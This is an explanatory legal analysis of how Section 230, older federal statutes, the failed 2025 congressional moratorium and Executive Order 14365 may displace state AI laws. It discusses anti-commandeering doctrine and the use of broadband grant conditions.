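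The better argument for Section 230 protection, made by Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, is that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose, and that its output depends on what the user types. Courts have long protected websites that offer such neutral tools. How far that protection covers chatbots probably depends on the request. If a user dictates a libelous sentence and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the libel is the user's, but if a user asks who a local radio host is and the chatbot falsely accuses the host of a crime, the user supplied none of the libel.

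In March 2026, a federal judge in California considered a case between those extremes. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that fraudsters promoting Chinese stocks had used Meta's generative AI to build and polish their Facebook ads. The judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from that claim. On the same day, in the companion case *Suddeth*, the judge dismissed a claim that Meta's algorithms had amplified similar ads, because Section 230 covers promoting other people's content. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes both rulings and reports that the plaintiffs lost anyway. *Bouck* is evidence of where judges may draw the line, but the judge assumed the allegations were true, and the ruling binds no other court.

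Some of the best-known chatbot cases have not addressed whether Section 230 protects chatbot output. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. OpenAI did not invoke Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, and won in a Georgia court in May 2025 on ordinary defamation rules. The court found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Plaintiffs can also avoid the statute by suing over a chatbot's design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenager who killed himself after months of chatbot conversations sued, alleging that the chatbot was a defective product.

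An appellate ruling on Section 230 protection may take years. On August 10, a Ninth Circuit panel held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant it that protection. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects that platforms will have to fight long and costly lawsuits before they can appeal. The same rule would apply to a chatbot company in that circuit that lost the Section 230 argument early in a case.

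### Hosts and developers

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a picture of a mayor taking a bribe, then posts it on a social network. Section 230 would block a state law that ordered the network to remove the picture. It would not block a law that punished the person who made and posted it, though the First Amendment might. If a state made the generator's developer liable, the developer would have to argue that Section 230 applies because the user alone created the picture, even though its model generated it. A network that runs its own generator, as X does with Grok, could lose Section 230 protection for images made with that generator.

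Most state AI laws don't raise a Section 230 issue because they regulate the company's own conduct. They require it, for example, to publish a safety plan, tell users that they are talking to a machine, or check hiring software for bias. Section 230 therefore threatens the parts of state deepfake laws that regulate platforms, but it gives AI developers little help against the rest of state AI law.

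### Other federal statutes that already displace state AI rules

Several older federal statutes preempt state rules on products and services that now use AI. Each covers only its own subject.

| Federal statute | Words that displace state law | A state AI rule it could displace | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Amendments of 1976 | Requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones | An extra safety test for diagnostic software that the FDA has individually approved | Most devices that the FDA cleared as equivalent to older ones |
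| Fair Credit Reporting Act | State requirements "with respect to any subject matter regulated under" listed sections | An extra notice when a lender's model rejects someone because of a credit report | Subjects outside the listed sections |
| Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) | State laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan" | A limit on algorithmic denials of care, where an employer pays the claims itself | Insurance policies, which states may still regulate |
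| National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | A state may set its own standard "only if the standard is identical" | A different performance standard for part of a self-driving car | Aspects of performance that no federal standard covers |

The leading case on medical devices is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure, and he and his wife sued under New York law. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the manufacturer. The FDA had reviewed that specific device in detail before approving it, so a jury finding that it should have been designed differently would have added a state requirement. But the FDA has cleared most AI-enabled devices by a quicker route, because they are substantially equivalent to products already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let state claims proceed against a device cleared that way, so the manufacturer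 of a typical AI scan reader gets much less protection than Medtronic did in *Riegel*.

The credit-reporting statute could affect more companies, because lenders, landlords and employers all use credit reports. Its listed subjects include the duties of a company that turns someone down because of such a report. A state that requires companies to explain automated decisions may therefore be unable to enforce that requirement for some rejections based on credit reports. The number of rejections affected depends on how broadly courts read the list. In *Consumer Data Industry Association v. Frey* (2022), the First Circuit held that states are not entirely barred from regulating one item on the list, the contents of credit reports.

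## The 2025 attempts in Congress to bar state AI laws

The older statutes each displace state AI rules on a single subject. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to suspend nearly all such rules at once, first through a budget bill and then through the annual defense bill. Both attempts failed, but they raised the question of whether the Constitution allows Congress to stop states from regulating an industry without regulating that industry itself. Any similar bill would face the same question.

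### The House's ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed its budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* gave the Commerce Department $500 million, partly to replace outdated computer systems with commercial AI. The section also contained a ten-year moratorium that barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" of their own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce."

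States could still have passed such laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought they were unlikely to pass them if they could not enforce them (Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*).

The definitions were broad. An automated decision system was any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produced an output such as a score or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. A credit-scoring model would probably have qualified, and so might a landlord's spreadsheet that ranked applicants by a statistical formula.

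The House made two main exceptions. States could enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty and any law whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI.

| State rule | Likely effect of the House text |
|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination | Suspended |
| The right to opt out of automated profiling, in 17 states' privacy laws | Suspended, though the rest of each privacy law would stay in force |
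| A criminal ban on spreading sexual deepfakes | Enforceable |
| A victim's right to sue over a sexual deepfake | Suspended if the law singles out AI |
| A law that speeds up licensing of an AI product and adds no duties | Enforceable |
| An ordinary negligence suit over a chatbot | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because of how the House arranged its exceptions. The bill mentioned "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any comparable product, inside the exception for laws that help companies deploy AI, and it joined the parts of that exception with "and". Read literally, a general law qualified only if its main purpose was to promote AI, and almost no general law has that purpose. A state would have had to argue instead that negligence law does not "regulate" AI.

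The criminal exception would also have given states an odd incentive to make their AI laws harsher on companies. A state that wanted to keep its chatbot disclosure rule could have replaced the civil fine, which the moratorium would have suspended, with a misdemeanor charge.

### Fitting a ban into a budget bill

Republicans used a budget bill because they held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate. A reconciliation bill, which changes taxes and spending to carry out a budget plan, needs only a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule lets senators remove any provision that does not affect the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on which provisions comply with the rule.

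A ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends money, so the House version was likely to fail that test. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it as a condition on federal grants. States would have to comply with the moratorium to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund for extending high-speed internet. MacDonough cleared this approach in June, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

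Cruz called the condition voluntary and said it applied only to $500 million of new money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disputed this in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). The draft denied noncompliant states any amounts "made available to carry out this section", and that section created the whole broadband program. The draft also let the Commerce Department take back money it had already committed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had posted that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which makes sense only if states could not realistically refuse the condition.

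On June 26 Bloomberg reported that MacDonough had advised Cruz to rewrite the provision, and the next day's draft fixed most of these problems. Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI still thought on June 30 that a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion (Arnold and Bullock 2025, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*).

Arnold and Bullock also found a less obvious problem. To survive the Byrd Rule, the moratorium had to be a "necessary term or condition" of the spending. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could meet that standard. But the draft also said that a state receiving the money could not "enforce" those laws, and it did not limit the penalty to losing the grant. Courts had read similar words in an airline statute as letting companies sue states. Arnold and Bullock argued that a company's right to sue cannot be a term of a grant if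 the company is not a party to it.

### The 99–1 vote

The moratorium's most important Republican critic was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians from imitations of their voices. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted general laws, including those on child online safety and rights over a person's voice or likeness. The exemption covered only laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

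The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed the list as a clarification of what the moratorium already exempted. In *The AI Moratorium*, published the night the text appeared, Arnold and Bullock (2025) doubted that the list would protect even the ELVIS Act, because AI companies bear nearly all of that law's burden. Tennessee could have answered that the Act covers any simulated voice, including a human impersonator's, but it would have had to win that argument in court. Every other state whose law a company called burdensome would also have had to win in court.

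Cantwell objected that social media companies would use the burden test against lawsuits over addictive algorithms, and called the deal "Section 230 on steroids" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Her worry was reasonable, since a recommendation algorithm fits the definition of an automated decision system. Her claim that the deal would also block decades-old robocall laws was weaker, because a machine that dials a list of numbers produces no score or recommendation, and few people would call it AI.

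On Monday, June 30, Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to strike the moratorium from the bill. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. The budget bill became law on July 4 without the moratorium.

The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the idea. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision, though he had said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press). If every Democrat voted to strike, four Republicans were enough to remove it, and once its supporters had lost, they had little reason to go on record for it.

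The dispute divided state officials from the technology industry more than it divided the parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulations. The National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation also backed the Senate provision. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a former press secretary to President Trump, led the governors. Megan Garcia, who sued Character Technologies over her son's death, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products without accountability.

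### The defense bill

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise revived the idea on November 17, 2025, saying that Republican leaders were looking at adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. The Byrd Rule does not apply to it, but ending Senate debate takes 60 votes, so Republicans would have needed Democratic support.

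Two days later the sponsors had still not released a text, but Trump endorsed the effort and called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". A ban on enforcement would have stopped states from enforcing their laws without creating a federal standard. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology said that it had nothing to do with defense, and noted that neither the Senate majority leader nor the Speaker of the House had done much to promote it.

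A coalition of technology companies lobbied for the measure with the support of the White House's AI chief, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Most Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed it. Parents' groups, unions and faith leaders also opposed it, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, and negotiators left it out of the final text, as MeriTalk reported. By then the White House was already drafting an executive order that relied on lawsuits and grant conditions instead.

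### The rule from *Murphy v. NCAA*

If the House text had become law, states would have challenged it under the anti-commandeering rule, which the Supreme Court developed in two cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* explains that in *New York v. United States* (1992) the Court rejected a statute that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or pass certain laws. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) it rejected one that made local police run background checks on handgun buyers.

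*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule against Congress ordering states to act to cover orders not to act. A 1992 federal statute, the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act (PASPA), barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey wanted to allow it, and the sports leagues sued, arguing that Congress had not made the state do anything. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion rejected the distinction because Congress was still dictating what a state legislature could and could not do.

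The leagues also argued that PASPA was ordinary preemption. Alito answered that a preemption provision must meet two conditions. First, it must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. Citing the Supremacy Clause is not enough, because that clause only ranks federal law above state law. Second, because Congress has power over people and companies rather than over states, the provision must be best read as one that regulates private actors. PASPA's ban on state authorization failed the second condition because it neither gave anyone a right to offer sports betting nor forbade anyone to offer it.

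The moratorium easily meets the first condition. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which includes most sales of AI. The House also added the words "entered into interstate commerce" before passing the bill.

Lawyers disagree about whether the House text met the second condition. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* argues that it did not, and that this "is not a close case". The text addressed only states and their subdivisions. It gave AI companies no stated right, placed no duty on them, and was not backed by a federal framework for AI. *Just Security* accepts that Congress can create a private right but argues that the right must be more than a side effect of an order to states. Otherwise, any such order could qualify as preemption. Congress could have defended PASPA, for instance, as protecting people's right to live in a state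 without legal bookmakers.

### Airlines and internet taxes

The best precedent for defenders of the moratorium is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. When Congress stopped controlling airfares, it also barred states from enforcing laws "related to" airlines' prices, routes or services, so that states could not bring back the controls it had removed. Like the moratorium, that clause is worded as an order to states. Yet the Court cited it in *Murphy* as valid preemption and warned against being "confused by the way in which a preemption provision is phrased". It read the clause as giving airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct", subject only to federal constraints.

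*Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) illustrates how such a right works. State attorneys general had written detailed guidelines for advertising airfares and threatened to enforce them under their ordinary consumer protection laws. The airlines sued, and the Supreme Court held that the 1978 Act preempted that enforcement. The Act did not mention a right to advertise, but the airlines could use it to stop the states. An AI company threatened with a suit under Colorado's law could have used the moratorium the same way.

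*Just Security* distinguishes the airline statute because it was part of a comprehensive federal scheme. The Department of Transportation could still punish deceptive fare advertising after *Morales*, for example. No federal agency supervises AI companies as closely, but federal laws on deception and discrimination apply to them, so the difference is one of degree.

Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, written while he was a student at Yale Law School, argues that the Constitution doesn't require a federal regulatory scheme to accompany preemption, and that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lacking one. Suppose Congress set labeling rules for drugs, preempted state labeling rules, and later repealed its own rules but kept the preemption clause. Riggs thinks the repeal could not turn a valid clause into an order to states. Opponents might reply that it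 would, but they would then need to explain why the federal duties on companies had made a difference, since a statute that commands states does not become lawful by also commanding companies.

Riggs has the better argument about most of the House text. PASPA gave private people no new freedom, since its purpose was to keep betting illegal. The moratorium would have freed companies from state duties, as the airline statute did, and a court could fairly easily describe that freedom as a right.

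Two parts of the House text would have been harder to defend. One is its effect on state governments' own use of AI. New Hampshire restricts its agencies' use of real-time biometric surveillance in public places. According to Cantwell's summary, the moratorium would have suspended such laws when an agency uses commercially available AI. Only the state agency would gain freedom from that, so Congress would be overruling a state's instructions to its own employees, which looks much more like commandeering than like airline deregulation.

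The other difficulty is the criminal exception, because a company doesn't have a federal right to do something that a state may still make a crime. Riggs answers that preemption clauses often target kinds of laws rather than kinds of conduct. For example, airlines control their own services, but state laws against prostitution still apply on planes. In his view, the company has a right not to be subject to certain laws. A court that took the phrase "engage in certain conduct" literally might reject that reading.

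Supporters of the moratorium also cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which at first suspended state taxes on internet access, and discriminatory taxes on online sales, for three years. Congress renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016. The act shows that Congress has used a moratorium on state law before, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it satisfies *Murphy*. Tech Policy Press reports that some scholars think *Murphy* would invalidate it, and argues that a narrow three-year tax ban is a poor comparison for a ten-year ban on a vast, ill-defined subject. The comparison does support the argument that a moratorium can give rights to private parties, since a person whom a state cannot tax has plainly gained something. The breadth of the AI moratorium is a good reason to vote against it, but the *Murphy* test depends on whom a law regulates, and a broad preemption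 clause can pass it as well as a narrow one.

### Redrafting the moratorium

Both sides would accept much the same solution. Riggs suggests making all persons immune from civil liability under state laws that regulate AI. *Just Security* agrees that Congress can satisfy the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, by explicitly creating a right to engage in an activity. A revised clause might read, "Any person may develop, sell or use an AI model in interstate commerce without complying with a state requirement specific to AI." The ban on state enforcement would follow from that right. The drafters should also exclude states' rules for their own agencies from the ban.

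Congress could add a federal duty, such as publishing a safety plan. On Riggs's reading, the Constitution does not require such a duty, but adding one would make the clause look more like the airline statute and address the complaint that nobody would be regulating AI. The Senate's approach of attaching conditions to money avoids much of the problem because a state can refuse a grant, though the state must be truly free to refuse.

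The explicit right that would help a moratorium under *Murphy* would also make it harder to pass in a budget bill. Arnold and Bullock objected under the Byrd Rule that the Senate draft gave companies rights they could enforce in court, and a redrafted clause would do so explicitly. A moratorium written to survive a constitutional challenge would therefore probably have to pass as an ordinary bill, with 60 votes in the Senate. Some of those votes would have to come from Democrats, who would likely ask for federal AI rules in return.

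## Executive Order 14365: lawsuits, a list of state laws and grant conditions

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine days after House Republican leaders gave up on the defense bill. Acting without Congress, he told the Justice Department to sue over state AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and federal agencies to look for grants they could withhold from the states that had them. A year later, the Justice Department has gone to court over laws in Colorado and Minnesota, Commerce has apparently not published its list, and no state appears to have lost a grant because of an AI law.

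In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argues that fifty sets of rules burden startups, that some states make developers build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. The only law he singles out is Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. A draft leaked in November had also criticized SB 53, California's safety law for the largest AI developers. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) thought that removing this criticism lowered the odds of a federal attack on SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

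### What an order can do to state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him. The Supremacy Clause does not include executive orders among the kinds of law that rank above state law, and an order binds people outside the government only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president the power he is using. The Supreme Court set the latter rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

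The Court applied similar reasoning to state law in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A treaty required Texas police to tell José Medellín, a Mexican citizen later sentenced to death for murder, that he could contact his consulate, but they did not. The International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review his case and others like it, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. The justices held that American courts could not enforce the international ruling as law unless Congress acted, and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own.

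Presidents have more power to override state law in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court ruled 5–4 against a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe in the Nazi era. It held that the law interfered with the president's policy of settling claims on such policies through agreements with Germany and other countries. Trump's order describes AI as a race with adversaries, which hints at a similar argument, but he did not invoke an agreement with any foreign government.

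Bullock points out that Trump did not claim that the order preempts anything. It directs officials to use powers they already have, and he qualified it with phrases such as "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Each part therefore has only the legal force that the statute behind it provides.

| What Trump ordered | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
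| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed; no sign of publication since |
| A notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | Missed; a September notice dealt only with building networks |
| A review of other federal grants | None | No sign of an AI condition |
| An FCC proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Not yet due, without a list |
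| An FTC statement on AI and deception | March 11, 2026 | Missed; the FTC sought comment on a proposal in July |
| A recommendation to Congress for a law preempting state rules | None | Published in March |

### The Litigation Task Force

S&P Global reported that the Justice Department created the AI Litigation Task Force in a memo dated a day before the deadline. The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Trump suggested arguing that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them, and left the attorney general free to use other grounds.

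The commerce argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, and recent precedent is against it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. Bullock reads the majority opinion to mean that a state law usually survives unless it deliberately favors local businesses, which the AI laws under attack do not. Supporters of a challenge, including a16z, prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

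The law in *Pike* required a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, to promote the state's growers, and the Court distinguished it from safety legislation. To strike down an AI safety law under *Pike*, a judge would have to decide that the law does little for safety, contrary to the judgment of the legislature that passed it. Six justices in *Ross* preserved the *Pike* test, so the government can still make the argument, but the task force would need a law with much weaker local benefits than the ones it most dislikes.

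The other suggestion was preemption by existing federal regulations, but few of them deal with AI, and a company with a good preemption claim could sue without the government's help. Bullock knew of no such suit against the most prominent state AI laws when he wrote in December 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has since challenged laws in Colorado and Minnesota, and the Justice Department sided with it in both states.

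Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any court ruled on the suits. Minnesota's law bans AI "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department filed a statement of interest in the Minnesota case, which lets the federal government give its view in a case between other parties. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling from the task force's work as something to watch for.

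The government's involvement can also help a company get past the *Younger* rule against halting state prosecutions, as it helped Kalshi in Arizona.

The Justice Department announced another AI task force in November 2026, with a different job. According to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, it coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement against misuse of AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

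### The missing list

The Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws had to identify, at a minimum, those that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the department had not released the evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast's November account of the year's federal moves does not mention one. No state law has therefore been officially designated "onerous". Colorado's act would have been the obvious first law to list, but the version Trump criticized no longer exists.

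The broadband condition applies to states whose laws are on Commerce's list. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, does not have to act until 90 days after Commerce publishes the list. It would then consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which could compete with state safety laws such as SB 53.

Even with a list, the FCC would have trouble showing that it has the authority to adopt such a standard. The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but called using the Act this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The FTC has clearer authority because its statute covers deceptive practices by AI companies, but its proposed statement on when that statute preempts state AI laws would not be a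 binding rule.

The White House sent Congress its recommendation, a four-page list of priorities, in March. Trump had ordered its drafters not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The last exception avoids the part of the 2025 moratorium that would have been hardest to defend under *Murphy*. But the exceptions don't limit the task force or the grant conditions. Bullock warned that the department could still sue over a child safety law, and that many disliked laws could be redrafted as child safety laws.

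Axios also reported that the White House was contacting legislators in Republican states to get them to change AI bills it disliked. The White House could do this without the list of state laws or a statute, and a promise of billions in broadband money made its requests harder to ignore.

### Broadband money as leverage

The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Senator Cruz had tried to use in 2025. Congress divided the money among the states by a formula based mainly on how many homes and businesses lacked good internet service. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, told each state its share in June 2023.

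In June 2025 NTIA restructured the program as the "Benefit of the Bargain". It dropped a preference for fiber-optic cable, which let cheaper wireless and satellite companies compete. It also canceled the final plans it had approved for Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada, and made every state choose its contractors again. These changes left over about $21 billion, roughly half the fund. States had planned to spend much of their leftover money on "non-deployment" uses, such as teaching people to use the internet, buying devices and training workers. Trump ordered Commerce to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds.

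Five days before the March deadline, NTIA postponed its guidance on non-deployment money. Its head, Arielle Roth, said the agency was "taking additional time to review the comments", according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*. In June she told a House hearing that the guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On September 3, NTIA instead issued a notice about building more networks in places the first round had missed. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that the notice left other uses to "subsequent guidance".

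The new building round could take $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, according to a New York Law School institute's initial estimate cited in StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion subject to the threat. An NTIA spokesperson said the next day that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) names six senators, two of them Republicans, who were still asking for it at the end of September.

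So far the delay has affected states whether or not they regulate AI. Wisconsin's governor, Evers (2026), wrote to Roth in April asking for his state's share of more than $300 million. Commerce's plans are also unclear. Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee in February that states would keep the non-deployment money, but nobody knew how the department would enforce the AI condition, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*.

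The funding threat has still deterred some legislatures from regulating AI. Louisiana officials warned that AI regulation could cost the state roughly $800 million, The Center Square reported, and AI bills there stopped after the White House brought up the funding. By April 1, the administration's actions had halted regulation in at least two states, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026). In Missouri, some lawmakers hesitated over an AI bill for fear of losing $900 million in broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

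Both are Republican states with many rural residents. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, had predicted this during the 2025 moratorium fight. They argued that small conservative states need the money, while California and New York can afford to give it up and keep their laws. The threat therefore puts the most pressure on the president's political allies.

The order's national effect looks small. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were "increasingly" regulating AI. Brennen's count of new state AI laws fell slightly in the first half of 2026, but the order is only one possible reason.

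California has meanwhile become a test of a similar condition, on internet regulation rather than AI. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, wrote that if the state accepted its $1.42 billion broadband grant, it could not enforce its internet regulations for 14 years. California wanted to keep its net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic, and its rules requiring a phone company to serve everyone in its area (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). In November it took the money and told Commerce by letter that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). If Commerce ever issues the AI condition,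 other states may also sign first and object afterward, but they would risk having to repay the money if they lose.

### May an agency add a condition Congress did not write?

In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court compared conditional federal grants to contracts because states can refuse the money. Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities claimed that the state, by accepting federal money, had taken on a duty to treat them in the least restrictive setting. The Court rejected the claim, reasoning that Congress must state a condition unambiguously because a state cannot accept terms it doesn't know about. Congress also may not surprise states with new terms after they have accepted.

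Congress did not mention AI in the BEAD statute. The administration has not set out its full legal theory, but McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, reconstructs it from the provisions Trump cited. NTIA may approve a state's plan only if the proposed use of funds is "in the public interest" and "effectuates the purposes" of the statute. The statute also allows any use that the head of NTIA finds necessary "to facilitate the goals of the Program". The argument is that AI applications need fast networks, so a state that burdens AI reduces demand for the networks BEAD pays for and works against the program.

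McGrail, who works for the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, thinks the states have the better reading. The approval test concerns "the use of funds proposed", so NTIA can reject a plan because it costs too much or connects the wrong places, but the test doesn't cover the state's other laws. Congress also fixed each state's share by formula and required NTIA to redistribute unused money by the same formula. An agency that could cut off a state for its AI policy could override that formula. The power to approve additional "uses" gives NTIA little support, since it widens what states may buy and doesn't affect which states qualify.

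Bullock's best objection is that the administration's theory has no limit. Cryptocurrency runs on fast networks too, so NTIA could equally punish a state for regulating that. The factual premise is also weak. Bullock finds it hard to see how a law requiring AI companies to publish safety information would affect anyone's ability to lay cable. The administration could answer that it is worried about demand for the cable, but households in rural Louisiana will want broadband whether or not chatbot companies have to file reports.

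If a judge found the statute ambiguous, the states would still have the advantage. *Pennhurst* requires grant conditions to be clear, and McGrail argues that the major questions doctrine also requires clarity, because NTIA would be using $21 billion to shape national AI policy. It is less certain that this doctrine applies, since courts have used it mostly for regulation rather than grants.

### Relatedness and coercion

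Even a condition written by Congress must meet the tests in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost. The Court held that a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the federal interest in the program, not make the state violate another part of the Constitution, and not be coercive. The drinking age was related to highways because young people drove across state lines to drink.

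McGrail expects the administration to meet most of these tests. Whether state AI law is related enough to broadband depends on the same claim about demand for networks. A judge who accepts that claim when reading the statute will probably accept it here too, and one who rejects it will not reach the question of relatedness. The link between state AI law and broadband is much looser than the one between teenage drinking and car crashes, and also looser than the one in California's dispute, where the state rules govern internet and phone service itself.

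Coercion is the states' weakest argument. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, over 10% of a typical state budget, if the state refused to expand the program. The broadband money is far smaller. McGrail estimates that West Virginia, among the most exposed states, could lose about $570 million, or 2.8% of one year's $20.4 billion budget. That is well above the share at stake in *Dole*, which was less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget. But West Virginia would lose the money only once, while Medicaid money arrives every year.

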